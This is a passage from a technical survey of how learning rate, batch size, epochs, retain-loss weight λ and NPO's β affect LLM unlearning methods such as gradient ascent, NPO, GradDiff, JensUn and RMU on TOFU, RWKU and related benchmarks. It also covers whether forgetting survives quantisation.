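With $k = 1$ and β = 0.1, ascent lowers the log-probability by 100 in 100 steps and by 200 in 200 steps. NPO lowers it by 29 in 100 steps and by 36 in 200 steps, and each further doubling adds only about 7. Since $k$ is roughly proportional to the learning rate, doubling the learning rate has the same effect here as doubling the number of steps. NPO should therefore tolerate an excessive learning rate much better than ascent, but it should also be harder to push to complete forgetting.

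AdamW rescales small gradients, which could in principle cancel this fading. But at its usual settings, it bases the rescaling on an average of gradient sizes over roughly the last thousand steps. In a 60-step run, the large early gradients still dominate that average and keep the later updates small.

In refusal training, the forget gradient is largest at the first step and disappears once the model has learned the refusal, because it is proportional to $1-q$, where $q$ is the probability of the refusal's next token. Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) derived this gradient in *Unlearning That Lasts* and measured its effect on KL-Div, their name for a version of refusal training that teaches the model to answer "No idea". The retain gradient starts at zero because the model has not yet changed, so nothing opposes the first large forget steps. Response quality dropped early in training and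 never recovered. Their own method, JensUn, also trains a refusal but uses a bounded loss whose gradient is close to zero at the start.

### Overshooting and stalling on TOFU

Wang and colleagues tracked gradient ascent and NPO over five epochs of unlearning TOFU's 5% forget set from Llama-2-7B. They used a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and a batch size of 16, or about 13 updates per epoch.

Under gradient ascent, Extraction Strength on the forget set quickly fell to zero, while the training loss kept falling. By the end of training, the model had collapsed, as it had on the 1% set. A falling training loss therefore does not show that more training is useful.

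For NPO, the average $W$ fell to almost zero shortly after the first epoch, and neither the loss nor the scores changed much afterwards. The learning rate warmed up over that first epoch, so the unlearning gradient nearly vanished at about the time the rate reached its full value. Wang and colleagues compare the effect to early stopping and call the result incomplete unlearning. The final model still scored 0.09 on the forget set, down from 0.77. The stall prevented a collapse but not serious damage, since the model had again kept only about 60% of its retention score.

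### Learning rate, batch size and epochs for the KL variant

Wang and colleagues then varied the basic training settings for the KL variant of gradient ascent. The table shows Extraction Strength on the forget set for Llama-2-7B after model mixing, which keeps retention roughly equal across settings.

| Setting | 1% forget set | 5% forget set | 10% forget set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
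| Learning rate 10⁻³ | 0.23 | – | 0.85 |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁴ | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.94 |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁵ | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| Learning rate 10⁻⁷ | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Batch of 4 | 0.11 | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Batch of 8 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Batch of 12 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| Batch of 16 | 0.17 | 0.52 | 0.34 |
| Batch of 20 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
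| 1 epoch | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| 2 epochs | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.32 |
| 3 epochs | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| 4 epochs | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.28 |

A learning rate of 10⁻⁷ did not change the forget score on any of the three forget sets, and 10⁻⁵ was the best value on each. At 10⁻⁴, unlearning probably did so much damage that mixing had to restore most of the original model, which also restored the forgotten answers. On the 10% set, answers were even easier to extract from the mixed model than from the original. Each learning rate in this sweep is ten times the previous one, so the results locate the best value only roughly and give little information about how wide the working range is. Phi-1.5, a smaller model, did slightly better at 10⁻⁶ than at 10⁻⁵ on the 5% and 10% sets.

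Batch size also affects training length, because larger batches mean fewer updates per epoch. With 200 pairs and five epochs, batches of 4 give 250 updates and batches of 20 give 50. Batches of 8 or 12 did best overall, which is consistent with an intermediate amount of training working best. However, on the 5% set the score rises from 0.06 at batch size 12 to 0.52 at 16, then falls to 0.37 at 20. Training length cannot easily explain this rise and fall. Each setting has only one score, so the cause could be random variation between runs.

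The best number of epochs depended on the size of the forget set. The 1% set needed three epochs, while the 10% set got its best score after one. An epoch on the larger set contains ten times as many updates, so the same number of epochs means a much longer run. More training could also worsen the score, which on the 5% set rose from 0.01 after three or four epochs to 0.10 after the default five.

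### Where forgetting starts and where utility breaks

Peleg, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*, searched learning rates separately for nine existing methods. With each method, they trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model for ten epochs to try to remove 25 facts about the 1986 Challenger disaster. They then asked about each fact directly, indirectly and in reverse (giving the answer and asking for the event), using many phrasings. A fact counts as forgotten only if none of the model's answers reveals it, and each fact accounts for four percentage points of the forgetting score.

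Three of the methods are new here. PDU treats unlearning as a constrained optimisation problem. WGA is a form of gradient ascent that weights the loss by the model's confidence, and SatImp also reweights the loss during training. The values in each table row follow the order of the learning rates. Before unlearning, the model revealed all 25 facts and answered 51.1% of the retain questions. A judge model rated response quality by comparing answers to general instructions with those of the original model, and a score of 50 means the two were equally good.

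| Method | Learning rates (× 10⁻⁶) | Facts still known (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Response quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 1 | 40, 8, 0, 0 | 46, 44, 41, 40 | 50, 47, 48, 43 |
| WGA | 5, 8, 10, 20 | 68, 44, 56, 56 | 45, 43, 40, 35 | 40, 39, 36, 28 |
| SatImp | 7, 8, 10, 30 | 100, 92, 88, 76 | 45, 43, 43, 33 | 41, 37, 34, 18 |
| PDU | 1, 3, 5, 8 | 100, 36, 20, 16 | 50, 47, 44, 41 | 49, 40, 22, 18 |
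| NPO | 5, 8, 10, 20 | 44, 16, 16, 4 | 35, 33, 30, 29 | 45, 37, 32, 9 |
| SimNPO | 7, 10, 20, 30 | 84, 72, 80, 68 | 44, 43, 34, 32 | 36, 33, 30, 18 |
| JensUn | 2, 4, 5, 8 | 96, 0, 0, 4 | 50, 46, 49, 47 | 46, 48, 45, 45 |
| UNDIAL | 50, 100, 500 | 100, 100, 68 | 46, 32, 1 | 31, 10, 1 |
| RMU | 30, 70, 100, 300 | 96, 100, 96, 76 | 51, 48, 48, 19 | 47, 42, 37, 4 |

Suppose a setting works if it leaves at most 10% of the facts and keeps retain accuracy at 40% or more. GradDiff then works at learning rates of 4 × 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁷ but narrowly fails at 10⁻⁶, where its unrounded retain accuracy is 39.7%. JensUn works at all three rates from 4 × 10⁻⁶ to 8 × 10⁻⁶, the highest value tested, so its working range spans at least a factor of two. No other method works at any rate tested. The sweep held the loss weights fixed, so some of the other methods may work at other combinations of settings.

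Singh and colleagues used plain gradient ascent on the RWKU benchmark to try to make a 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 model forget ten famous people. At a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁸, the model could still complete 73% of the fill-in-the-blank statements about them. At 7 × 10⁻⁸ it completed only 4%, but its accuracy on related knowledge fell from 40% to zero and its ordinary text became mostly repetition. Any working learning rate between those values would lie in a range spanning a factor of 2.3. Such a sudden collapse is expected from the single-token gradient, which does not shrink once the model has forgotten the answers.

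With a retain loss, the model can tolerate a higher learning rate before it collapses. On the same benchmark, GradDiff was run at 10⁻⁶, fourteen times the rate at which plain ascent collapsed. It cut the fill-in-the-blank score to 5% and kept 31% accuracy on related knowledge, down from 60%. Forgetting still starts abruptly. On the Challenger facts, raising GradDiff's learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁷ to 5 × 10⁻⁷ reduced the number of known facts from ten to zero. On Ministral, another model with three billion weights, the share of known facts fell from 72% at 10⁻⁷ to zero at 3 × 10⁻⁷.

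WGA and SatImp remove far less knowledge at the rates tested. WGA always leaves at least 44% of the Challenger facts, and raising the rate above 8 × 10⁻⁶ damages retention without removing more. PDU removes more, but when 20% of the facts remain, response quality has fallen by more than half, even though retain accuracy still looks acceptable.

NPO responds more gradually to increases in learning rate. On RWKU, a fivefold increase, from 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, lowered the fill-in-the-blank score only from 84% to 55% and accuracy on related knowledge from 53% to 39%. On the Challenger facts, NPO damaged the model before forgetting was complete. At 5 × 10⁻⁶, the lowest rate in the search, the model retained 44% of the facts, but its retain accuracy had already fallen by a third. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, only one fact remained, and response quality had dropped to 9.

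Singh and colleagues also found that utility fell before forgetting was complete on LPF (Less Prominent Facts), their set of 100 questions about five historical events. Raising NPO's learning rate from 7 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ reduced the share of answers that the model still knew from 11% to 1%. Retain accuracy had already dropped from 53% to 25% at the lower rate, and it fell to 15% at the higher one. SimNPO needed higher rates, with the model still knowing 29% of the answers at 2 × 10⁻⁵ and 8% at 5 × 10⁻⁵. At the higher rate, its responses were judged worse than the original model's almost every time. NPO's gradient shrinks as the model forgets, which makes a sudden collapse less likely, but in these tests NPO had no range of learning rates that gave complete forgetting and left utility intact.

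**Refusal training.** A refusal gives training an endpoint, but the model can lose a lot of useful knowledge before reaching it. On LPF, raising KL-Div's learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ reduced forget accuracy from 66% to 1% and retain accuracy from 48% to 22%. Full DPO, which trains the model to refuse and also lowers the probability of the true answer, changed more gradually on RWKU. From 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵, its fill-in-the-blank score fell from 79% to 48% and its accuracy on related knowledge from 58% to 34%.

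UNDIAL needs much higher learning rates than the other methods before it removes any of the Challenger facts, and the model loses its utility first. At 5 × 10⁻⁴, a thousand times GradDiff's best rate, 68% of the facts remained and retain accuracy was 1%.

RMU also failed at every rate to remove the Challenger facts. At 3 × 10⁻⁴ the model retained 19 of them, even though its score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, was no better than guessing. On LPF, however, raising RMU's rate from 10⁻⁵ to 7 × 10⁻⁵ reduced the share of known answers from 35% to 12%, while MMLU fell from 59% to 50%. At 10⁻⁴, MMLU fell further without any more forgetting.

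Much of this contrast comes from differences in the test questions. After RMU with a lower retain weight and a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the model revealed only 8% of the Challenger facts when Peleg and colleagues asked directly, but 96% when they asked in reverse. LPF has no equivalent reversed questions. If RMU had been tested only with direct questions, it would have appeared to have a working learning rate, but no rate worked on the full test.

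The choice of retain questions can hide damage in the same way. In the LPF learning-rate search, GradDiff's retain accuracy at 10⁻⁵ was 59%, above the original model's 53%, but the search used the same retain questions as training. On 100 new questions, accuracy fell from 60% to 49%. Singh and colleagues also say that raising the forget weight can break a model much as raising the learning rate does, but they do not vary that weight in their learning-rate table.

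### Training for longer at the same rate

If NPO stalls early, extra epochs should make little difference. When Singh and colleagues doubled the training on RWKU from five epochs to ten, NPO's fill-in-the-blank score fell only from 55% to 53%, and its score on direct questions rose slightly, from 50% to 53%. The model trained with GradDiff continued to forget. Its score on direct questions fell from 22% to 9%, and its accuracy on related fill-in-the-blank statements fell from 36% to 31%.

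NPO responded more strongly to a higher learning rate than to longer training. At five epochs, doubling the learning rate from 5 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ lowered its fill-in-the-blank score from 65% to 55%. In the simplified formula, doubling the learning rate has the same effect as doubling the number of steps, so the difference must come from something the formula leaves out, perhaps the retain loss. If an NPO run has stalled, raising the learning rate may help more than training longer.

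Singh and colleagues compared runs of 200 and 400 steps on LPF, then fine-tuned the unlearned models on the retain questions to see whether the forgotten answers returned. The win rate in the table measures response quality, and 0.5 means a tie with the original model.

| Method | Win rate, 200 steps | Win rate, 400 steps | Answers recovered, 200 steps (%) | Answers recovered, 400 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
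| GradDiff | 0.22 | 0.15 | 53 | 53 |
| KL-Div | 0.36 | 0.38 | 51 | 51 |
| RMU | 0.37 | 0.36 | 24 | 23 |
| JensUn | 0.48 | 0.53 | 23 | 3 |

After 200 steps, GradDiff had only 2% of the answers left to remove, so the next 200 mostly lowered its response quality and did not make its forgetting more durable. For JensUn, the extra steps cut the share of recovered answers from 23% to 3% with no loss of quality. Whether a longer schedule helps or harms therefore depends on how the loss affects the model after it stops giving the forgotten answers.

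JensUn's training curve also shows a risk of stopping too soon. Retain loss rose during the first 50 steps. By step 100, the model no longer gave any of the forgotten answers, but retain accuracy didn't return to its original level until around step 175, so stopping as soon as forgetting was complete would have left the model with lower retain accuracy.

Runs with the same learning rate and number of steps can still give different results. Singh and colleagues trained two models with NPO on LPF, using the same learning rate and total amount of training. One run used 60 epochs of the original questions, and the other used ten epochs with five paraphrases added for each question. Both models forgot nearly everything, with 3% and 6% of the answers left, but on new retain questions the first scored 14% and the second 45%. Repeating the same few examples appears to have been far more harmful than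 training for equally long on varied ones.

### Is the method at fault, or the schedule?

Researchers disagree about how to interpret damage to retained knowledge when evaluating a method. One view is that a large rise in the retain loss is usually a sign of badly chosen settings. With a suitable learning rate, the retain loss should barely rise, and comparing models that have both lost much of their ability is a poor way to predict how the methods would perform in use.

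Others agree that a lower forget learning rate would let the retain loss keep up better, though still not perfectly, but object that training would take much longer. They argue that a fast schedule can be a fair test if every method gets the same one, because it shows how much each method disrupts the model for a given amount of compute. On this view, the useful result is that one method reaches the same forgetting, with the same damage, in fewer steps. Researchers could also switch off the retain loss, train each method until it causes a small fixed amount of damage, and compare how much each has removed.

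Part of the disagreement is about two sources of damage, the loss itself and steps that are too large. When the learning rate is already very small, lowering it further slows training but barely changes the path the weights follow. If the loss leads through poor models along that path, a lower rate will not help. At a high rate, each step can overshoot the path before the retain loss can correct it, and a lower rate does prevent that damage.

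A sweep that halves the learning rate while doubling the number of steps could separate damage caused by the schedule from damage caused by the loss. Only damage from the schedule should shrink. The searches on the Challenger facts and LPF changed the rate with the length fixed, and the runs of 200 and 400 steps changed the length with the rate fixed. These experiments cannot settle the question, but they make it unlikely that an overly fast schedule explains every failure. For example, RMU at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ kept almost all its retain accuracy, yet the model still recalled 24 of the 25 Challenger facts. A slower schedule with the same $\eta T$ could have prevented little damage there, and most of the forgetting would still have remained to be done.

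### Whether forgetting survives compression

A low learning rate protects retained knowledge, but it may also leave the forgetting easy to undo. Developers often compress a finished model by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Four-bit quantisation rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 values.

If a group of weights runs from −0.08 to 0.08, the 16 values they can round to are about 0.011 apart. A weight that unlearning has moved by 6 × 10⁻⁴ then has about a 6% chance of rounding to a different value, so about 94% of such weights end up exactly where they would have been without unlearning. With five times the learning rate, weights could move up to five times as far, and at that distance about 28% would round differently.

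This fits the results of Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues (not the group that proposed NPO). They found that a higher learning rate makes unlearning more robust to quantisation, according to *Downgrade to Upgrade* (Lang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). However, in most of the sweeps above, a higher rate also removed more of the knowledge that should stay.

Lang and colleagues looked at the optimiser instead. They ran NPO on the news and book tasks in MUSE with four optimisers that use different amounts of information about the gradient. Sophia also estimates the curvature of the loss, Adam uses the full gradient, and 8-bit Adam uses a compressed version. The simplest, 1-bit Adam, keeps only the sign of each weight's update:

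$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(m)$$

where $m$ is the update direction that Adam would have used.

Before quantisation, the four optimisers gave similar forgetting and utility. After 4-bit quantisation, the models trained with Adam and Sophia recovered more of the forgotten text and facts than the one trained with 1-bit Adam, and Sophia's recovered the most. Performance on retained questions also rose, whereas quantising the original model lowered it. Lang and colleagues conclude that quantisation partly reverses unlearning, restoring both wanted and unwanted knowledge. A sweep that scored models only at full precision would have shown little difference between these optimisers.

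Lang and colleagues argue that cruder updates add noise to training, so the model settles in a region where small changes to the weights have less effect. They extend the idea to zeroth-order optimisers, which estimate the gradient by comparing the loss at nearby weights. Unlearning with these optimisers is less precise but withstands later changes to the weights well, so Lang and colleagues propose combining them with ordinary gradient steps. How far the weights move during unlearning may also matter. A sign update moves every weight by the full learning rate at each step, while Adam takes smaller steps when the gradient is noisy. 1-bit Adam can therefore move the weights further at the same learning rate, so a fair test of the noise explanation would need to match the distance moved.

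Singh and colleagues quantised their JensUn model trained for 400 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. It gave none of the forgotten LPF answers at eight or four bits. They report no such test for the 200-step model or for the other methods, so the bounded loss, the longer training or the learning rate could each explain why quantisation did not bring the answers back.

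## Loss weights and constants inside the forgetting loss

The retain weight λ sets how strongly training protects retained knowledge while the forget loss changes the model. At each step, the two losses produce gradients $g_f$ and $g_r$, and the optimiser receives their weighted sum:

$$g = g_f + \lambda\, g_r$$

Where the two gradients have opposite signs, a model weight moves in the direction set by the forget loss only if $|g_f|$ is larger than $\lambda|g_r|$. Raising λ therefore reverses the direction in which some weights move. Weights that barely affect the retain set have a $g_r$ close to zero and keep moving as before.

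### Why only the ratio matters

Adam changes each weight by

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $m$ is a running average of the gradient, $v$ is a running average of its square, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Doubling both loss weights doubles $m$ and $\sqrt{v}$, so the step stays the same. A forget weight of 0.125 with a retain weight of 1 is equivalent to λ = 8. Gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient above a fixed length, is an exception. Peleg and colleagues clip at a length of 1, and larger loss weights would push more steps over that limit.

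Published values of λ are easy to misread for this reason. *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searched SimNPO's λ from 0.2 to 0.3, with λ on the retain loss in its formula. Peleg's team gave SimNPO a forget weight of 0.125 and a retain weight of 1, a retain-to-forget ratio of 8. If both papers followed their formulas, their ratios differ by a factor of about 30, even though the λ values and the forget weight look similar.

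Changing λ also changes the speed of forgetting. When the retain gradient makes up most of the total, $\sqrt{v}$ grows in proportion to λ, so the forget loss's share of each step shrinks by the same factor. Doubling λ then slows forgetting about as much as halving the learning rate. A λ sweep with a fixed learning rate and number of steps therefore varies both protection and forgetting speed.

### Why the retain term starts weak

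Consider one token of a retained answer, with probability $q_0$ in the original model and $q$ now. The retain loss pushes its logit up by

$$1-q \ \text{ (ordinary retain loss)}, \qquad q_0-q \ \text{ (KL version)}$$

If $q_0$ is 0.95, the first push starts at 0.05 and the second at zero. Once $q$ has dropped to 0.60, they are 0.40 and 0.35. The retain term responds to damage, so it has little effect until some damage has happened.

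With gradient ascent, the opposing push on a forget token is $1-p$, which approaches 1 as the token's probability $p$ falls. If both pushes act equally strongly on the same weights, the ordinary retain loss balances ascent when $\lambda(1-q)=1$, or

$$q = 1-\frac{1}{\lambda}$$

At λ = 1, the balance comes only when the retained token's probability has fallen to 0. It comes at a probability of 0.5 for λ = 2, 0.9 for λ = 10 and 0.99 for λ = 100. Real forget and retain examples overlap only partly, so the damage should be smaller, but the calculation shows why equal weights offer little protection against ascent.

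The order reverses for forget losses whose gradient fades during training. Peleg and colleagues describe this in their own refusal-based method, where the forget gradient dominates early and then vanishes, after which most updates come from the retain loss. A fixed λ can be too low at the start of such a run and higher than necessary at the end, which is why some newer methods adjust the balance automatically.

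### λ from 1 to 100 on TOFU

Wang and colleagues tried eight values of λ with GradDiff and the KL variant on two models. The tables show Extraction Strength on the forget set after model mixing, so lower is better.

**GradDiff**

| λ | Llama-2-7B, 1% | Llama-2-7B, 5% | Llama-2-7B, 10% | Phi-1.5, 1% | Phi-1.5, 5% | Phi-1.5, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
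| 1 | 0.09 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.49 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.49 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

**KL variant**

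| λ | Llama-2-7B, 1% | Llama-2-7B, 5% | Llama-2-7B, 10% | Phi-1.5, 1% | Phi-1.5, 5% | Phi-1.5, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.36 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.04 | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| 7 | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.50 |
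| 50 | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.43 |

On Llama's 5% set, GradDiff's score follows the expected pattern, falling from 0.44 at λ = 1 to 0.34 at λ = 2 and 0.09 at λ = 4, then rising to 0.45 at λ = 10. A λ that is too low probably does the same harm as a learning rate that is too high, so mixing has to undo much of the forgetting along with the damage. When λ is too high, the model forgets little.

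The best λ for the 5% forget set does not carry over to the 10% set. Doubling λ from 2 to 4 cuts the remaining score by nearly three quarters on the 5% set but raises it from 0.10 to 0.32 on the 10% set. Wang and colleagues recommend λ = 2 for GradDiff in general, although λ = 4 leaves a lower score on the 5% set.

The KL variant does best on Llama at a λ of about 10 or 20, and it tolerates very large values better than GradDiff does. At λ = 100, GradDiff's scores are close to the original model's, while the KL variant still forgets about half or more. The different retain losses may explain this. GradDiff's ordinary loss trains on retained answers from the first step, and a λ of 100 makes that gradient large enough to outweigh the forget loss. The KL gradient is zero until the model has changed, so the forget loss determines the first steps even when λ is large.

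No λ makes GradDiff work well on Phi-1.5's 10% set, where it scores between 0.47 and 0.52, against 0.53 before unlearning. Part of the contrast with Llama comes from the evaluation, which required Phi-1.5 to keep 95% of its retention score and Llama only 90%.

### What the zigzags say about noise

Some of the jumps are too abrupt to be the effect of λ alone. On Llama's 5% set, the KL variant's forgetting score goes from 0.54 at λ = 7 to 0.10 at λ = 10. Mixing was supposed to bring both models to a retention score of 0.745, but the λ = 7 model ended at 0.770 and the λ = 10 model at 0.721, so the model with the better forgetting score also retained less.

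Small errors like this matter because the forget score changes quickly with retention near the original model. Between the λ = 10 model and the original, the forget score rises by 0.68 and retention by only 0.11, which is about 0.06 for every 0.01 of retention. At that average rate, bringing the λ = 10 model up to the target would raise its forget score from 0.10 to about 0.25. The λ = 7 model's retention was above the target, so its forget score of 0.54 is higher than it would be at the target. A large part of the drop in forget score between the two models could therefore be calibration error.

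Wang and colleagues also ran one NPO setting, λ = 1 and β = 0.5, in two sweeps. On Llama, the two scores are 0.25 and 0.31 on the 1% set, 0.50 and 0.61 on the 5% set, and 0.63 and 0.61 on the 10% set. On Phi-1.5, the two scores differ by at most 0.03 on every set. A score difference of 0.1 between neighbouring values of λ on Llama is therefore weak evidence that one value is better.

The λ sweep may also have used smaller batches than the paper's standard size of 16. The KL variant's score of 0.10 at λ = 10 on the 5% set matches, to four decimal places, its score with batches of 8 in the batch-size sweep. With batches of 16, it scored 0.52. If the λ sweep did use batches of 16, two runs with the same settings differed by 0.42.

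GradDiff's low score at λ = 4 on the 5% set is more reliable. The models at λ = 2, 4 and 10 all have retention scores between 0.743 and 0.749, so calibration cannot explain the difference. On reworded versions of the answers, the score also dips at λ = 4, but by less. The three models score 0.32, 0.22 and 0.41, against 0.41 for the original model. So λ = 4 is probably better on the 5% set, though it leaves about half of the original score on the reworded answers.

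Rewording the answers also reveals a difference between two settings of the KL variant. On the 5% set, the models trained with λ = 10 and λ = 20 score 0.10 and 0.12 on the original answers, but 0.15 and 0.39 on reworded ones, so the λ = 20 model had forgotten mostly the exact phrasing.

### λ on the Challenger facts

Peleg and colleagues chose a learning rate for each method, then varied λ on the same 25 Challenger facts. The table expresses their pairs of weights as the ratio λ. The original model's retain accuracy was 51%, and a response quality of 50 again means a tie with the original model.

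| Method | λ | Facts still known (%) | Retain accuracy (%) | Response quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.5, 1, 2, 5 | 68, 0, 4, 60 | 47, 41, 45, 47 | 49, 48, 46, 47 |
| WGA | 0.5, 1, 2, 5 | 52, 44, 72, 72 | 43, 43, 43, 43 | 35, 39, 35, 36 |
| PDU | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 64, 56, 36 | 48, 47, 47 | 36, 43, 40 |
| NPO | 0.5, 1, 3, 5 | 20, 16, 12, 20 | 18, 33, 40, 41 | 24, 37, 42, 46 |
| SimNPO | 4, 8, 16 | 60, 72, 84 | 41, 43, 42 | 34, 33, 30 |
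| SatImp | 5, 10, 20 | 84, 88, 92 | 42, 43, 43 | 33, 34, 30 |
| UNDIAL | 0, 0.25, 1 | 100, 100, 100 | 32, 23, 15 | 10, 3, 3 |
| RMU | 0.5, 2, 6 | 100, 96, 100 | 50, 51, 50 | 47, 47, 44 |
| JensUn | 0.25, 0.5, 1, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 4 | 50, 49, 49, 50 | 46, 45, 45, 47 |

GradDiff meets the thresholds used for the learning rates (at most 10% of facts left and at least 40% retain accuracy) at λ = 1 and λ = 2 but not at 0.5 or 5. JensUn meets them at all four values, which span at least a factor of eight. NPO comes close at λ = 3, where it leaves 12% of the facts and has a retain accuracy of 39.8%. No other method comes close at any λ tested.

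JensUn was not robust to changes in λ on every model. On a Qwen model with nine billion parameters, raising λ from 1 to 2 at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶ increased the share of facts the model knew from 0% to 88%.

At λ = 5, GradDiff behaves as if its learning rate were too low, as expected from the step-size argument. The result at λ = 0.5 is harder to explain, because a weaker retain term should give more forgetting, yet the model kept 68% of the facts. Qwen showed the same pattern, with 48% of the facts remaining at λ = 0.5 and 8% at λ = 1. In both cases retain accuracy was higher at λ = 0.5, as if training had not progressed as far.

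NPO also forgot less and had lower retain accuracy at λ = 0.5 than at λ = 1 on all three models that Peleg's team tested. This may be because the training data pairs each forget question with a similar retain question. A stronger retain term may teach the model to separate the facts from the style of the question, so the forgetting carries over to new phrasings. No experiment has isolated this effect.

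For UNDIAL, a higher retain loss weight λ made retention worse. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, retain accuracy fell from 32% with no retain loss to 15% at λ = 1. The learning rate was already high enough to cause heavy damage, and adding a retain loss did not make the steps smaller.

### β in NPO

The gradient weight in NPO shrinks sooner when β is larger, so β should control how far unlearning goes before it stalls. Wang and colleagues tested ten values of β at λ = 1 and again scored the models after mixing.

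| β | Llama-2-7B, 1% | Llama-2-7B, 5% | Llama-2-7B, 10% | Phi-1.5, 1% | Phi-1.5, 5% | Phi-1.5, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.11 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.39 | 0.47 |
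| 4 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| 7 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

The four zeros are not successes, because the retention score is also zero in each case. Calibration should make this impossible, since the search can always fall back on nearly all of the original weights. A likely cause is a numerical failure in which training produces weights that are not valid numbers, which would make any mixture with the original weights invalid too. An evaluation error would produce the same scores, and Wang and colleagues do not explain these rows. On the 1% set, β = 7 works while 5 and 10 fail, so the failures do not start or stop at a single threshold in β.

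Among the remaining results, only Llama on the 1% set shows a steady trend, with the score rising from 0.13 to 0.29 as β goes from 0.05 to 7. This is consistent with a larger β stopping unlearning sooner. In the other results, a hundredfold change in β changes the score about as much as repeating a run does.

Mixing may hide part of β's effect, because the calibration picks the mixing proportion afresh for every β.

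The low value of λ may also make β look unimportant. Wang and colleagues fixed β at 0.5 after this sweep and then varied λ, with these results on Llama:

| Forget set | λ = 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 5% | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.39 |

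On the 5% set, λ = 50 leaves 0.04 and the common default of λ = 1 leaves 0.61. Apart from the failed run, no β that Wang and colleagues tried at λ = 1 came near 0.04. Their NPO uses the KL retain loss and, like the KL variant, works best with a large λ. This suggests that the form of the retain loss affects the best λ at least as much as the form of the forget loss does. These sweeps don't show whether β matters more at λ = 50, because Wang and colleagues varied β only at λ = 1.

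A low score can also overstate forgetting. In *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked an NPO-trained model what language an invented author writes in. The probability of the original answer had fallen from 0.98 to 0.06, but the model still correctly replied "She mainly writes in English". They argue that when training lowers the probability of one answer, much of that probability moves to likely alternatives, which are often paraphrases. A β that further lowers the probability of the original wording therefore does not necessarily remove the fact.

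### Exponents in WGA and SatImp

NPO and SimNPO apply one weight to a whole answer. WGA gives every token its own weight, $p^\gamma$, where $p$ is the token's current probability. (Yang and colleagues write β for the exponent γ, and Li and colleagues write α.) If training treats the weight as a constant within each step, the gradient is

$$p^{\gamma}\,\nabla\log p = \nabla\!\left(\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\gamma}\right)$$

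WGA minimises $p^\gamma/\gamma$, which cannot go below zero. At γ = 1 it minimises the probability $p$ itself, and as γ goes to zero its gradient approaches that of ordinary gradient ascent.

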